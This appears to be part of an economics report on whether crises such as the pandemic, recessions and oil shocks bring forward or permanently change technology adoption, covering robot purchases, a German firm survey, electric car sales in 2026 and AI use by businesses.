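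Completion rates can fall during a crisis even when more people finish courses. If 5 percent of the usual 10 million newcomers finish a course, that is 500,000 people. If only 3 percent of the 30 million crisis newcomers finish, that is 900,000 people, even though the completion rate is two-fifths lower. The number of people who finish a course each year is a better measure of lasting use than registrations or the completion rate.

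Later growth may also come from a new cause, such as interest in generative AI, which took off after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People who enrol to learn about AI are not evidence that lockdown habits lasted. If yearly enrolments in the example later rise from 10 to 15 million, and 5 million of them are in AI courses, excluding those courses brings the total back to 10 million and leaves no crisis effect. But this may subtract too much, because some of these learners would have taken a different course if there had been no AI boom. If 2 million of them would have, enrolments without the boom would have been 12 million, 2 million more than before the crisis.

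## Automation: do firms install new technology in a downturn?

Schools and households took up new technology in 2020 because the pandemic had removed the alternatives. A factory owner considering a robot can usually carry on with the existing staff and machines, so a crisis affects the decision mainly through sales, costs and expectations. Some economists argue that firms automate during a slump because reorganising costs less then, an idea that also underlies predictions that a recession will speed up AI adoption. Others argue that firms put off the purchase until they have more cash and a clearer idea of what they will sell.

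### Two opposed mechanisms

Installing a machine often means stopping production, which costs a firm less in a slump. Suppose a new assembly line costs £100,000 and will save £250,000 over its life, but the factory has to close for 20 days while engineers install it. In good times the factory earns £10,000 a day, so the closure costs £200,000, more than the £150,000 the firm would gain from the line. In a slump the factory earns only £4,000 a day, so the closure costs £80,000 and the firm comes out £70,000 ahead. The firm has no reason to remove the line when demand returns, so it keeps using it after the slump ends.

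In general, the firm installs the line if

V − I > d × m

where V is the total saving, I is the price, d is the number of days closed and m is the profit lost per day. A slump lowers m, but it can also lower V, because an idle line saves nothing. If the owner expects the slump to last long enough to cut the saving by 30 percent, to £175,000, the gain before closure costs falls to £75,000 and the installation no longer pays. The argument therefore works best for slumps that are deep but short.

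The second mechanism depends on the firm's ability to wait. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 and has no resale value. It will save £180,000 if demand recovers and £40,000 if it doesn't, and the owner thinks the two are equally likely. The average saving is £110,000, so buying now gains the firm £10,000 on average. In a year, though, the owner will know whether demand has recovered. If it has, the firm can buy the machine then and gain £60,000, having lost £20,000 in savings by waiting. If it hasn't, the firm doesn't buy. The average gain from waiting is therefore £30,000, three times the gain from buying now.

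If the owner were certain of saving £110,000, the firm would buy the machine at once, so uncertainty alone can cause the delay. Lack of cash is a separate obstacle. A firm with £60,000 in the bank and no access to credit can't buy the machine even if its owner is sure of the saving.

A delay in buying machines does not have to reduce the stock of equipment permanently. The stock returns to its trend if firms later buy the postponed machines on top of their normal purchases, but it stays below trend if they only resume their normal pace.

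### Routine jobs and job adverts

The best-known evidence for automation in recessions comes from employment. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) studied American jobs made up of routine tasks, such as assembly work and much office work, and jobless recoveries, in which output picks up after a recession but employment takes years to follow. According to the summary in *Pandemics and Automation* (Saadi Sedik and Yoo, 2021), they found that essentially all of the loss of routine jobs occurs in downturns, and that recent jobless recoveries are largely due to this loss.

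Employment figures show when jobs were lost, which may be long after firms bought the technology that replaced them. A bank could install new software in 2005, keep its clerks while business is good, and dismiss them in the 2009 recession. In the employment figures, the bank would appear to have automated in 2009. Also, many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which shrinks in most recessions whether or not firms automate.

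Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested the explanation outside the United States, using 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. If it were right, other rich countries should have had jobless recoveries too, because they were also losing routine jobs to machines. But employment did not recover more slowly after the more recent recessions, even in industries that relied heavily on routine tasks or were more exposed to robots. Technology may still have contributed to jobless recoveries in the United States, but something else about the country would then have to explain why it did not have that effect elsewhere.

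Hershbein and Kahn (2018) compared online job adverts across American cities before and after the financial crisis. Employers raised their requirements for education, experience and skills more in cities that the recession had hit harder, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Capital investment also increased more where requirements rose more, which suggests that firms were buying equipment and looking for people who could use it.

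Employers can also raise their requirements simply because many people are applying. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016) found that employers lowered their requirements as the American labour market recovered between 2010 and 2014. The large number of applicants probably explains part of the rise in requirements after 2008, but not all of it, since harder-hit cities still had higher requirements in 2015. The comparison between cities can't show whether the recession raised or reduced automation in the country as a whole, because of the missing intercept problem.

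### Adoption over the business cycle

Studies that follow technologies directly mostly find that adoption slows when the economy is weak. Anzoategui and colleagues found this in British and American data, with an especially large drop among British firms in 2008–09. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) cites Campello and co-authors' (2010) finding that more than half of firms cancelled or postponed planned investments in that crisis.

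Research and development (R&D) falls less than other investment in a recession and sometimes rises. Aghion and co-authors (2012) found in French data that R&D's share of investment rose in downturns among firms without credit constraints, but that this pattern weakened or reversed as credit became tighter. So the first mechanism better describes firms that can borrow, and the second better describes firms that are short of money.

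This does not show that new technology spreads faster in a recession. Few firms do research, and most buy their new technology from others. A slump could therefore leave the supply of inventions intact while reducing the number of firms that use them.

### Robots after earlier epidemics

Unlike an ordinary recession, an epidemic makes human labour riskier to rely on, because workers may fall ill or have to keep their distance and robots don't. Leduc and Liu (2020) built a model in which a pandemic reduces demand but makes firms so unsure of their workers' productivity that they automate more on balance.

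Saadi Sedik and Yoo, of the International Monetary Fund, looked for this effect in 18 industries across 40 countries. They examined four epidemics between 2000 and 2014 and followed robot installations until 2018. For each period after an epidemic, they estimated

robots installed per 1,000 employees = β × (1 if the country had an epidemic, 0 if not) + controls

Two years after an epidemic began, firms had installed about 0.35 more robots per 1,000 employees than they otherwise would have, and after four years about 0.7 more. The 90 percent confidence interval for the four-year effect is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.3 robots per 1,000 employees. These estimates control for differences between countries and industries, earlier robot purchases and world economic growth. An alternative calculation in percentages gives an increase of about 20 percent after four years.

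The larger problem is that the estimate may not isolate the effect of epidemics. Of the 57 cases in which the paper counts a country as affected, 37 come from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which happened during the financial crisis. Saadi Sedik and Yoo controlled for five-year periods rather than single years, because a control for 2009 would have absorbed the effect of an epidemic that hit almost every country at once. A general rise in robot purchases after 2009, for example because economies recovered or robots improved, could therefore look like an effect of swine flu.

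They checked this by leaving out swine flu, and the effect was about the same size but less precise. But SARS in 2003 was mostly an Asian epidemic, and the six countries the paper counts as affected are all European. The four countries it lists for Ebola in 2014 (Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States) had only a handful of cases, which are unlikely to have led many factory owners to buy robots. If such episodes seem to raise robot purchases as much as a worldwide pandemic, the method may be picking up something other than disease.

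Saadi Sedik and Yoo also report a clear effect after epidemics with many cases or a sharp economic downturn, and none after milder ones. They estimate that four years after an epidemic, there were 1.5 more robots per 1,000 employees if case numbers were high and 2.3 fewer if they were low. But the estimate for low case numbers has a standard error of 2.7, so mild epidemics could have had as large an effect as severe ones. The study is at best weak evidence that epidemics speed up automation.

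### The German firm survey

From October 2021 to July 2022, Arntz and colleagues surveyed managers by telephone at 3,003 German workplaces, a sample representative of all industries and sizes. The managers estimated what share of their equipment was frontier technology, which controls itself and is fully integrated into the firm's central IT system. Examples are cloud computing in an office and software that coordinates all the machines in a factory. An ordinary personal computer or industrial robot belongs to an older category.

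The managers also named their most important frontier investment since 2016 and said whether they had made it before or during the pandemic. Those who had made it during the pandemic said whether the pandemic was the reason. The managers then answered similar questions about secondary investments. The table shows the results for office technology. The yearly rates use the average length of each period, 3.54 years before the pandemic and 2.11 years during it.

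| Office technology | Before | During | Before, per year | During, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that made their main investment | 22.3% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Firms that made any investment | 25.6% | at least 12.6% | 7.2% | at least 6.0% |
| Resulting rise in the frontier share of equipment | 3.20 points | 0.64 points | 0.90 points | 0.30 points |

The yearly rate of main investments fell by nearly half. The rate for production technology fell further, from 3 percent of firms a year to 0.5 percent, and almost no firms said they had invested in it because of the pandemic.

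The second row looks different because many firms made small purchases. If we count secondary investments, the share of firms investing each year fell by no more than about 17 percent. But firms that invested because of the pandemic raised the frontier share of their equipment by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for investments before the pandemic. Overall, frontier technology spread at only a third of its earlier pace.

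Arntz and colleagues calculated the loss by assuming that this earlier pace would have continued:

expected rise = 3.20 × 2.11 / 3.54 = 1.91 points

loss = 1.91 − 0.64 ≈ 1.3 points

At 0.90 points a year, the loss equals 1.4 years of normal investment, so the pandemic's lead time, in the terms used for home working and online shopping, was −1.4 years. This estimate depends on a short pre-pandemic trend and on managers' memories. A second baseline, which depends on neither, comes from the plans for the next five years that 465 of the firms stated in an earlier survey in 2016. Measured against those plans, the loss was about 1.5 points.

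The pandemic also changed what firms bought. Tools for remote work and communication made up little more than 10 percent of office investments before the pandemic, but more than half of those made because of it. Among investments made during the pandemic for other reasons, their share was over 20 percent. The shares of cloud computing and online sales technology fell slightly. The remote-work tools seem to have helped more staff work from home. In firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of staff working from home rose by 21 percentage points more than in similar firms that did not, although the firms that invested may have been better suited to home working anyway.

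Arntz and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to general uncertainty and weak demand. Lack of cash was probably not the main reason, because the German government gave firms generous support. They found no reliable link between a firm's investment and its own exposure to the pandemic, measured for instance by forced closures, lost revenue or local hospital admissions. A study that compared hard-hit firms with others would therefore have found no effect, even though investment had fallen in both groups.

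There are signs of the first mechanism too. Firms that invested during the pandemic for other reasons made more use of short-time work, a scheme in which the state pays part of the wages of employees whose hours have been cut. Some may have installed new equipment while production was worth little and the state was subsidizing wages. But only about 4 percent of firms made their main office investment in this way, far too few to offset the purchases that others dropped.

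Arntz and colleagues found no sign of a planned catch-up. Investments made before the pandemic were associated with more ambitious plans for the next five years, but investments made during it were not. This is not a strong test, because the firms most likely to catch up are those that postponed a purchase, and the survey had no question about cancelled projects. The small group of firms whose main investment was due to the pandemic did have more ambitious plans than firms that had not invested.

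### Why other surveys found a push

Two other studies seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Gathmann and co-authors (2024) reported that half of German firms invested in digital technologies during the pandemic, and described this as a push. Barth and co-authors (2022) found that Norwegian firms adopted new technologies in response to COVID-19.

Much of the disagreement between the German studies comes from what they counted. Gathmann and co-authors included all digital investments, such as laptops bought so that accountants could work at home. The other survey did not class personal computers as frontier technology. The pandemic could easily have increased purchases of laptops while reducing purchases of factory software.

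The studies also used different comparisons. If half of firms invest during a pandemic, the pandemic increased investment only if fewer would have invested in an ordinary period of the same length. Counting the firms that say they bought something because of the pandemic has the same limitation, since it leaves out what other firms decided not to buy. In the survey by Arntz and colleagues, 10.1 percent of firms made an office investment because of the pandemic, which on its own would look like an increase.

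So both conclusions can be true. Many German firms adopted some new technology in response to the pandemic, while the spread of the most advanced equipment slowed.

### Robot purchases since 2019

Robot statistics cover more countries and run to 2026, but they count machines rather than firms, and most of those machines would not count as frontier technology in the German survey. The next table shows how many industrial robots factories installed each year, in thousands. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from successive annual reports by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that later revised some of them slightly. The 2024 figure for China is also from the IFR, and the 2025 figures are from *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

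| Year | World | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 382 | 140 | 242 |
| 2020 | 384 | 168 | 216 |
| 2021 | 517 | 268 | 249 |
| 2022 | 553 | 290 | 263 |
| 2023 | 541 | 276 | 265 |
| 2024 | 542 | 295 | 247 |
| 2025 | 603 | 354 | 249 |

Worldwide, installations rose in 2021 and 2022 and never fell back to their 2019 level. Outside China, most of the rise disappeared: installations fell by about 11 percent in 2020, climbed to 265,000 by 2023, and fell to 249,000 in 2025, only 3 percent above 2019. If installations outside China would otherwise have stayed at their 2019 level, the retention ratio is about 30 percent.

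The world total had also been growing before the pandemic. Popa gives 254,000 installations for 2015, which implies growth of about 32,000 a year up to 2019. On that trend, installations would have reached 478,000 in 2022 and 542,000 in 2024. Actual installations were 75,000 above the trend in 2022 and matched it in 2024. This result depends on the baseline, because 2019 was a weak year. Factories installed about 420,000 robots in 2018, and if the trend is based on 2015 to 2018 instead, even the 2022 figure is well below it. The surge would then be a partial recovery from a slump that began before the pandemic.

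The gap opened again in 2025, but only because installations in China rose by 20 percent. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes the IFR's president, who credits a ten-year-old national robotics strategy. The rise came too late to be part of the pandemic jump.

Orders show firms' decisions earlier than installations do. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, publishes order figures for North America. The table compares orders in the first nine months of several years, using figures from IFR's *North American Automation Market Shattering Records in 2017*, Vision Systems Design's *Q3 Robot Orders Put 2021 on Track for Biggest Year Yet* (2021), RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026), Today's Machining World's *Robot Orders Increase in Q2 as Automation Demand Broadens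 Across Industries* (2026) and O'Shei's *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (2026).

| January to September | Robots ordered |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 27,294 |
| 2020 | 21,072 |
| 2021 | about 28,900 |
| 2025 | 26,441 |
| 2026 | 28,984 |

Orders in 2026 were almost the same as in 2021 and only 6 percent higher than in 2017. They had risen after 2021, but A3's full-year count then fell 30 percent, from about 44,200 orders in 2022 to about 31,200 in 2023.

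Even the apparent recovery to the 2021 level may be overstated. The total rose by 17 percent between 2024 and 2025, from about 31,300 to 36,766, but A3 reported growth of only 6.6 percent because it compared the same group of companies in both years. The rest of the increase presumably comes from companies that had not reported before. Without them, orders in the first nine months of 2026 would be closer to 26,000, about a tenth below 2021.

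The most recent growth also has new causes. Orders rose by only 2 percent in the first half of 2026, then by 24.8 percent in the third quarter. O'Shei reports that in that quarter orders from semiconductor and electronics firms nearly doubled and orders from car-parts suppliers rose by 90 percent, while carmakers ordered just 7.5 percent more. An A3 executive attributed much of the increase in robot purchases outside carmaking to improvements in the technology (Power & Motion's *Robot Orders Continue Growth Trend in Second Quarter 2026*).

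Japanese robot makers, who export most of their output, received orders for 67,003 units in the same quarter, 36 percent more than a year earlier. Their association attributes part of the demand to AI-related investment (JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026)).

The number of robots in use has kept growing. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's stock grew by 9 percent in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Most of the additional robots that firms bought in 2021 and 2022 are still working, but the collapse in North American demand in 2023 suggests that firms made some of those purchases earlier than they otherwise would have.

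### Infection, recession and labour shortage

The pandemic gave firms at least three possible reasons to change their plans for automation, and the timing of purchases helps to separate them.

In North America, robot orders were 23 percent lower in the first nine months of 2020, before vaccines were available, than in the same months of 2017. Orders should have risen if firms had wanted robots as protection against infection. The German survey also found almost no production investment due to the pandemic, and no link between investment and local hospital admissions. Caselli and co-authors (2020) found that industries with more robots had a lower risk of contagion, so robots probably offered some protection. But firms could get much of that protection faster and more cheaply with masks, screens and staggered shifts.

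The 2020 recession fits the second mechanism better than the first. Purchases outside China fell when output was low and rose as the economy recovered, whereas we would expect the opposite if most firms had used the slump to reorganise. But orders can still rise when uncertainty is high. In autumn 2025 an A3 executive described a difficult year for investment because of economic and policy uncertainty, yet third-quarter robot orders were 11.6 percent higher than a year earlier (Food Logistics' *Robot Orders Accelerate as Automation Becomes Strategic Imperative for F&B, OEMs*).

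Labour shortages are harder to distinguish from delayed purchases, because both would have raised robot orders in 2021 and 2022, when demand had returned and many employers could not find staff. But firms that had caught up on delayed purchases would then return to their normal pace of buying, while firms that still could not hire would have reason to keep buying. American unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout 2023, but robot orders fell by 30 percent. This suggests that the earlier rise came from delayed purchases and perhaps some purchases brought forward from later years, though higher interest rates may also have discouraged buyers.

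Over longer periods, scarce labour probably does encourage automation. The IFR, whose members include robot makers, expects ageing populations to support demand for years, but its own figures show that ageing does not determine what firms buy in a given year. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, yet its factories installed 19 percent fewer robots in 2025, and German installations fell by 8 percent. In South Korea, which also has an ageing workforce, installations have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. South Korean manufacturers already have 1,066 robots for every 10,000 employees, seven times the world average according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), so they may already have automated many of the easiest jobs.

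## Energy price shocks: early purchases or lasting change?

A jump in car sales after an oil shock may just be purchases that households would have made later anyway. Cars and heating systems last for many years, and owners can often replace them a little sooner than planned, as some firms probably did with robots. Figures on remote work during a fuel shortage don't have this problem, because people can't do next year's remote work in advance.

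### Buying earlier and buying something different

Suppose a household plans to replace its old car with an electric one next year, but petrol becomes expensive, so it buys the electric car now. This borrowed demand makes electric car sales one higher this year and one lower next year, and by the end of next year the household owns the car it would have owned anyway. Now suppose a second household was about to buy a petrol car and chooses an electric one instead. Total car sales don't change, no dip follows, and there is one more electric car on the road until somebody scraps it.

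The table shows a town whose residents normally buy 100 cars a year, 20 of them electric. In year 2, high petrol prices add 10 electric sales.

| Electric cars sold | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Ten households buy a year early | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Ten households switch, in year 2 only | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
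| Ten households switch every year | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 110 |

Electric sales in year 2 are the same in all three cases with a shock. Total car sales give an earlier clue, because they rise to 110 and then drop to 90 if people buy early but stay at 100 if they switch. The electric share is less reliable, because it can rise even when electric sales don't. If 30 petrol buyers put off their purchases, the share rises from 20 to almost 29 percent.

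When people expect high energy prices to last longer, they have much more reason to switch to an electric car, but no more reason to buy one a year earlier than planned. Suppose an electric car saves £600 a year in fuel at normal prices and £900 during the shock. A household that buys a year earlier than planned gains an extra £300, however long the shock lasts. A household that would not otherwise have switched also gains an extra £300 if the shock lasts one year, but £3,000 if it lasts ten.

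### The American scrappage scheme of 2009

The clearest case of people buying early comes from a subsidy during a recession, not from an energy price shock. Between 24 July and 24 August 2009, the American government's Cash for Clunkers scheme paid car dealers $3,500 to $4,500 for each old car that a customer traded in. Drivers bought 677,842 cars under the scheme, which cost the government $2.85 billion.

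Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared 957 American cities by their exposure to the scheme, measured as the number of eligible old cars in summer 2008 relative to car purchases in 2004. Purchases had followed similar paths in high- and low-exposure cities before the scheme, then rose much more in the high-exposure ones. Treating the least exposed tenth of cities as unaffected, they estimated that the scheme led to about 360,000 extra car purchases in July and August. By that estimate, nearly half of the subsidised purchases would have happened in those two months anyway. The later journal version, *The effects of fiscal stimulus*, puts the increase at 370,000.

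High-exposure cities then bought fewer cars than the others for five months in a row. By the end of March 2010, seven months after the scheme ended, this drop had offset almost all of the extra purchases, and by June there was no significant difference. The June estimate is not very precise. Its 95 percent range rules out the whole increase having lasted, but up to about 40 percent of it could have.

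Government economists had expected a much slower reversal, over three to five years. The White House (2010) set out their argument that many of the sales came from "a far more distant future" and checked it against national sales figures. But those figures also reflect other events, such as the interest-free loans that Toyota offered in March 2010 and other carmakers copied. Such offers reached high- and low-exposure cities alike, so the city comparison largely removes their effect. However, the comparison would miss any effect the scheme had on all cities equally (the missing intercept problem).

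Mian and Sufi counted cars of every kind, so their result does not show whether the scheme changed which cars people bought. The scheme required buyers to choose a more efficient model, so it could have lowered fuel use without changing the total number of new cars.

### The oil shocks of the 1970s and the gas crisis of 2022

Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and stayed high until they collapsed in 1986. S&P Global's *Global oil shock offers boost for EV switching, fossil phaseout* (2026) reports that, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), these shocks led governments to introduce fuel-efficiency standards. The US Congress passed its standards in 1975, and they first applied to 1978 model-year cars.

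According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, new American cars and light trucks averaged 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975, 22.0 in 1987 and 19.3 in 2004. So 70 percent of the gain remained 17 years after the peak, although petrol was cheap for most of that time. The shocks probably caused only part of this lasting gain, because engineers would have improved engines anyway.

High fuel prices and the standards both encouraged efficiency until 1986, so it is hard to say which caused the improvement. The years after 1986 are more informative because only the standards remained. Efficiency slipped mainly because buyers moved from cars to vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, which counted as light trucks and faced looser standards. Many buyers evidently wanted larger vehicles again once fuel was cheap, which suggests that regulation did more to preserve the gain than any change in tastes.

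Europe's gas crisis was shorter. Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, peaked that August and had fallen most of the way back by the following summer. Sales of heat pumps, which replace gas boilers and run on electricity, rose from about 2.2 million in 2021 to 3 million in 2022, according to the European Heat Pump Association. They fell to about 2.3 million in 2024 and began to recover in 2025. Sales had been growing quickly before the crisis, so by 2024 they were well below their earlier trend.

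German figures suggest that early purchases of heat pumps do not explain all of the later fall in sales. The German heating industry's association counted 356,000 heat pump sales in 2023 and 193,000 in 2024. Sales of all heating systems fell just as steeply, from about 1.31 million to 712,500, so the heat pump share was 27 percent in both years. Many owners had rushed to buy gas boilers in 2023, before a law on renewable heating took effect, so much of the early buying was of the old technology. About 300,000 heat pumps were sold in 2025, nearly half of a smaller market. Gas had by then been far below its peak price for two years, but the state was paying up to 70 percent of the cost of a new system.

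In both cases, where a rule or subsidy continued to support the new technology, adoption lasted after fuel prices fell. The 1970s shocks also lasted long enough for carmakers to redesign their models, while the gas crisis was over before many households could find an installer. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. A short shock can also have lasting effects, as Brazil's electricity rationing did. But heat pumps had another disadvantage in 2022, because expensive gas also raised the price of the electricity they run on.

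### European car registrations in spring 2026

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, which responded by blockading the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By the end of March, petrol prices in the European Union had risen by 15.4 percent. The increase was below 10 percent in Slovakia, Ireland and Italy but above 20 percent in Austria, Belgium and Sweden.

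Fieles-Ahmad, Kvasnicka and Libet (2026), in *War, Oil, and the Demand for Electric Cars*, examined new car registrations in all 27 EU countries from January to April of 2025 and 2026. Their method amounts to

effect in April = (April − average of January and February, 2026) − (April − average of January and February, 2025)

The 2025 figures remove the usual seasonal pattern. In March, registrations were higher than expected for both battery-electric cars (14.3 percent) and petrol cars (13.5 percent). In April, battery-electric registrations were up 21.7 percent, while petrol registrations showed no clear change. The battery-electric share of new cars rose by 1.7 percentage points, or 9.2 percent of its level before March, but this estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from about 0.1 to 3.4 points.

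The response was stronger where drivers could charge easily and cheaply. In April, the share rose by 2.4 points in countries with an above-median density of charging stations, and by 4.1 points in the quarter of countries with the highest density. It rose by 3.6 points where charging cost less than the median and not at all where it cost more. This resembles the state dependence of India's mobile wallet. But Austria and Belgium, which are among the countries with the most charging stations, also had some of the largest petrol price rises, so charging may not explain the whole difference.

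The shock affected every EU country, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in March and April 2026 but not a year earlier, such as new models or subsidies. Buyers often wait weeks or months for a car, so some who registered one in April must have ordered it before the attack. Fieles-Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the effect will last, but think it might, because the war may have made people reconsider what a petrol car could cost them in future crises.

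### Sales around the world up to November 2026

Global sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). They recovered in the second quarter, when 50 countries set records and sales roughly doubled in Australia, Brazil, India, Korea and Vietnam, as Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported. The table shows changes in October from a year earlier, using figures from the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence in AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026).

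| Region | January–March 2026 (IEA) | October 2026 (Benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| World | −8% | +8% |
| Europe | nearly +30% | +36% |
| China | down | −12% |
| North America | down in the US | +24% |
| Other countries | +80% in Asia Pacific without China, +75% in Latin America | +85% |

Europe's growth looks less remarkable compared with the previous year. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that European sales had already grown by more than 30 percent in 2025, after the EU tightened its emission standards for cars.

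The share of battery-electric cars alone accelerated more. In the first ten months of 2026 they made up 23.4 percent of new cars in the EU, up from 16.4 percent a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026). The carmakers' association ACEA put the share at 13.2 percent for the same months of 2024. If it had kept growing by 3.2 points a year, it would have reached 19.6 percent in 2026. The actual share was 3.8 points higher, which put it about 14 months ahead of that trend.

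The oil shock doesn't explain the whole gap. Nedelea (2026) points out in *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October* that Germany introduced a subsidy for private buyers and that the number of electric models on sale in Europe grew by about half in a year. Benchmark also attributes Europe's growth to subsidies, emission rules and new models, as well as fuel prices.

So far there is little sign that people in the EU are buying electric cars earlier than planned. In October, they registered 106,000 more battery-electric cars than a year earlier, but only about 24,000 more cars in total, while petrol and diesel registrations fell by around 30 percent. Most of the increase in electric cars therefore seems to come from people who switched from another kind of car. Some people could still have bought electric cars early without raising the total, if a similar number of petrol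 buyers were putting off their purchases.

German car orders, which react faster than registrations, show a similar pattern. VDA's *Deutscher Pkw-Markt* (2026) reports that German carmakers received 72 percent more domestic orders for battery-electric cars in November than a year earlier, while total domestic orders did not change. Battery-electric cars made up 38 percent of registrations that month.

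In Britain, electric cars' share of new registrations reached a record 34.3 percent in November, but Xinhua's *Britain's new car registration logs robust growth in November* (2026) attributes the record to carmakers' year-end push to meet a legal sales target. The share for the year to date was only 27.2 percent, against a target of 33. If carmakers discount heavily in November and December, some customers will buy then instead of in January. Any drop in January sales caused by these early purchases would have little to do with oil prices.

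### China and the United States

China seemed to respond most strongly. *The Iran war is accelerating the EV transition* (Gioino, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the electric share of Chinese car sales rose by 11.4 percentage points between February and May, to nearly 63 percent. That rise accounted for 61 percent of the worldwide increase.

However, February was a poor starting point because China had just brought back a 5 percent purchase tax and reduced its trade-in support (Outlook Business, 2026). Some buyers had probably bought in 2025 to avoid the tax. China's electric share for the whole of 2025 was nearly 55 percent, so the rise from that level was about 8 points. Goldman's global increase also shrinks when measured against the whole of 2025, from 3.4 points to about 1.

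The electric share of Chinese car sales also rose partly because petrol car sales fell sharply. Youd (2026), in *China's PV retail sales plunge 27% in October*, attributes that month's fall to weak sales of both electric and petrol cars. If electric sales fell by 12 percent and all sales by 27 percent, the electric share rose by about a fifth even though fewer electric cars were sold. Chinese manufacturers meanwhile exported a record of almost 600,000 electric cars and plug-in hybrids in October. Some of the growth in other countries therefore reflects a larger supply of Chinese cars as well as expensive petrol.

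In the United States, the end of a subsidy affected electric vehicle sales more than the oil shock did. A federal tax credit of $7,500 expired in September 2025, and many people bought just before the deadline, which distorts comparisons with the previous year. North American sales were 44 percent lower in September 2026 than a year earlier (Krivevski, 2026, *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026*), but in October they were 24 percent higher than a year earlier. If sales were the same in both months of 2026, these figures imply that they fell by 55 percent between September and October 2025.

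Early purchases probably explain only part of the American decline. Axios' *Global, U.S. EV sales show a tale of two markets* (2026) reports that sales of battery-electric cars were still 23 percent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, seven months after the credit ended. Seven months after the scrappage scheme ended, purchases had almost returned to normal. Losing the credit seems to have lowered sales for longer, and Benchmark's data manager says the market has stabilised at a lower level. Petrol at more than $4 a gallon raised the electric share by only 0.1 percentage points between February and May.

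### Which sales pattern would show borrowed demand

It is too early to calculate a retention ratio for the 2026 shock, because fuel prices were still pushing up European sales in October. Long delivery times will delay the answer further. Volkswagen has reportedly taken more than 50,000 orders for its small electric ID. Polo, and Nedelea writes that some German buyers face waits of up to 21 months. Registrations could therefore keep rising into 2028 even if new orders stopped in early 2027, so orders will give an earlier and clearer signal than registrations.

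If the price shock mainly led people to buy electric cars earlier than planned, sales should later fall below the trend expected without the shock, and this shortfall should eventually equal the earlier excess. If people switched only while petrol was expensive, sales should return to the trend without falling below it. If the change was lasting, sales should stay above the trend well after petrol became cheap again.

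Goldman's two scenarios leave out the first two possibilities. In its "temporary acceleration" scenario, the electric share stays at its raised level until the end of 2027, and electric cars would reduce oil demand by 0.13 million barrels a day. In its "persistent acceleration" scenario, the share continues to climb, and the reduction would be 0.32 million barrels a day. If the shock only brought purchases forward, its effect on oil demand would shrink towards zero.

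Researchers could adapt Mian and Sufi's method by comparing countries where petrol prices rose by more than 20 percent with countries where they rose by less than 10. If the first group bought more electric cars at first, then fewer until its lead disappeared, that would be strong evidence that higher petrol prices had only brought purchases forward. Researchers would have to allow for national subsidies, which could easily affect sales more than petrol prices did.

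Government responses to the crisis may complicate the test. Vietnam and some of its neighbours plan to extend tax incentives for electric cars, while dozens of governments have subsidised petrol and diesel, which weakens the reason to switch. In July, the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) raised the expected electric share of 2026 car sales from 28 to 29 percent, citing new and continued policy support as well as sales momentum. If the new incentives outlast the oil shock, sales could stay high even in countries where expensive petrol alone would have raised them only temporarily.

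## AI deployment after a future disruption

A forecast of how a crisis would affect AI adoption needs to state the current level of adoption, its trend and which use of AI it covers. A firm can take out an AI subscription one month and cancel it the next, whereas an electric car stays on the road for years. Other uses of AI are much harder to start or stop because staff have to reorganise their work around them.

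### AI use in late 2026

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The survey counts any use in the previous two weeks, so a shop where one employee consults a chatbot counts the same as a heavily automated office. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 17.3 percent in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent around the end of September 2026, a rise of about 8 points a year. Most of the growth came after early May. The share had stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December until then, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

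The record is short because the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question on AI use in November 2025. Before then, businesses reported only AI used in producing goods or services; since then, they have reported AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent reported using AI in September 2025 and about 30 percent in February 2026. Joining the two series would show a rise of 18 points in five months, most of it probably due to the new wording. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. If a crisis came in 2027, researchers would have barely a year of comparable data from which to estimate the counterfactual trend.

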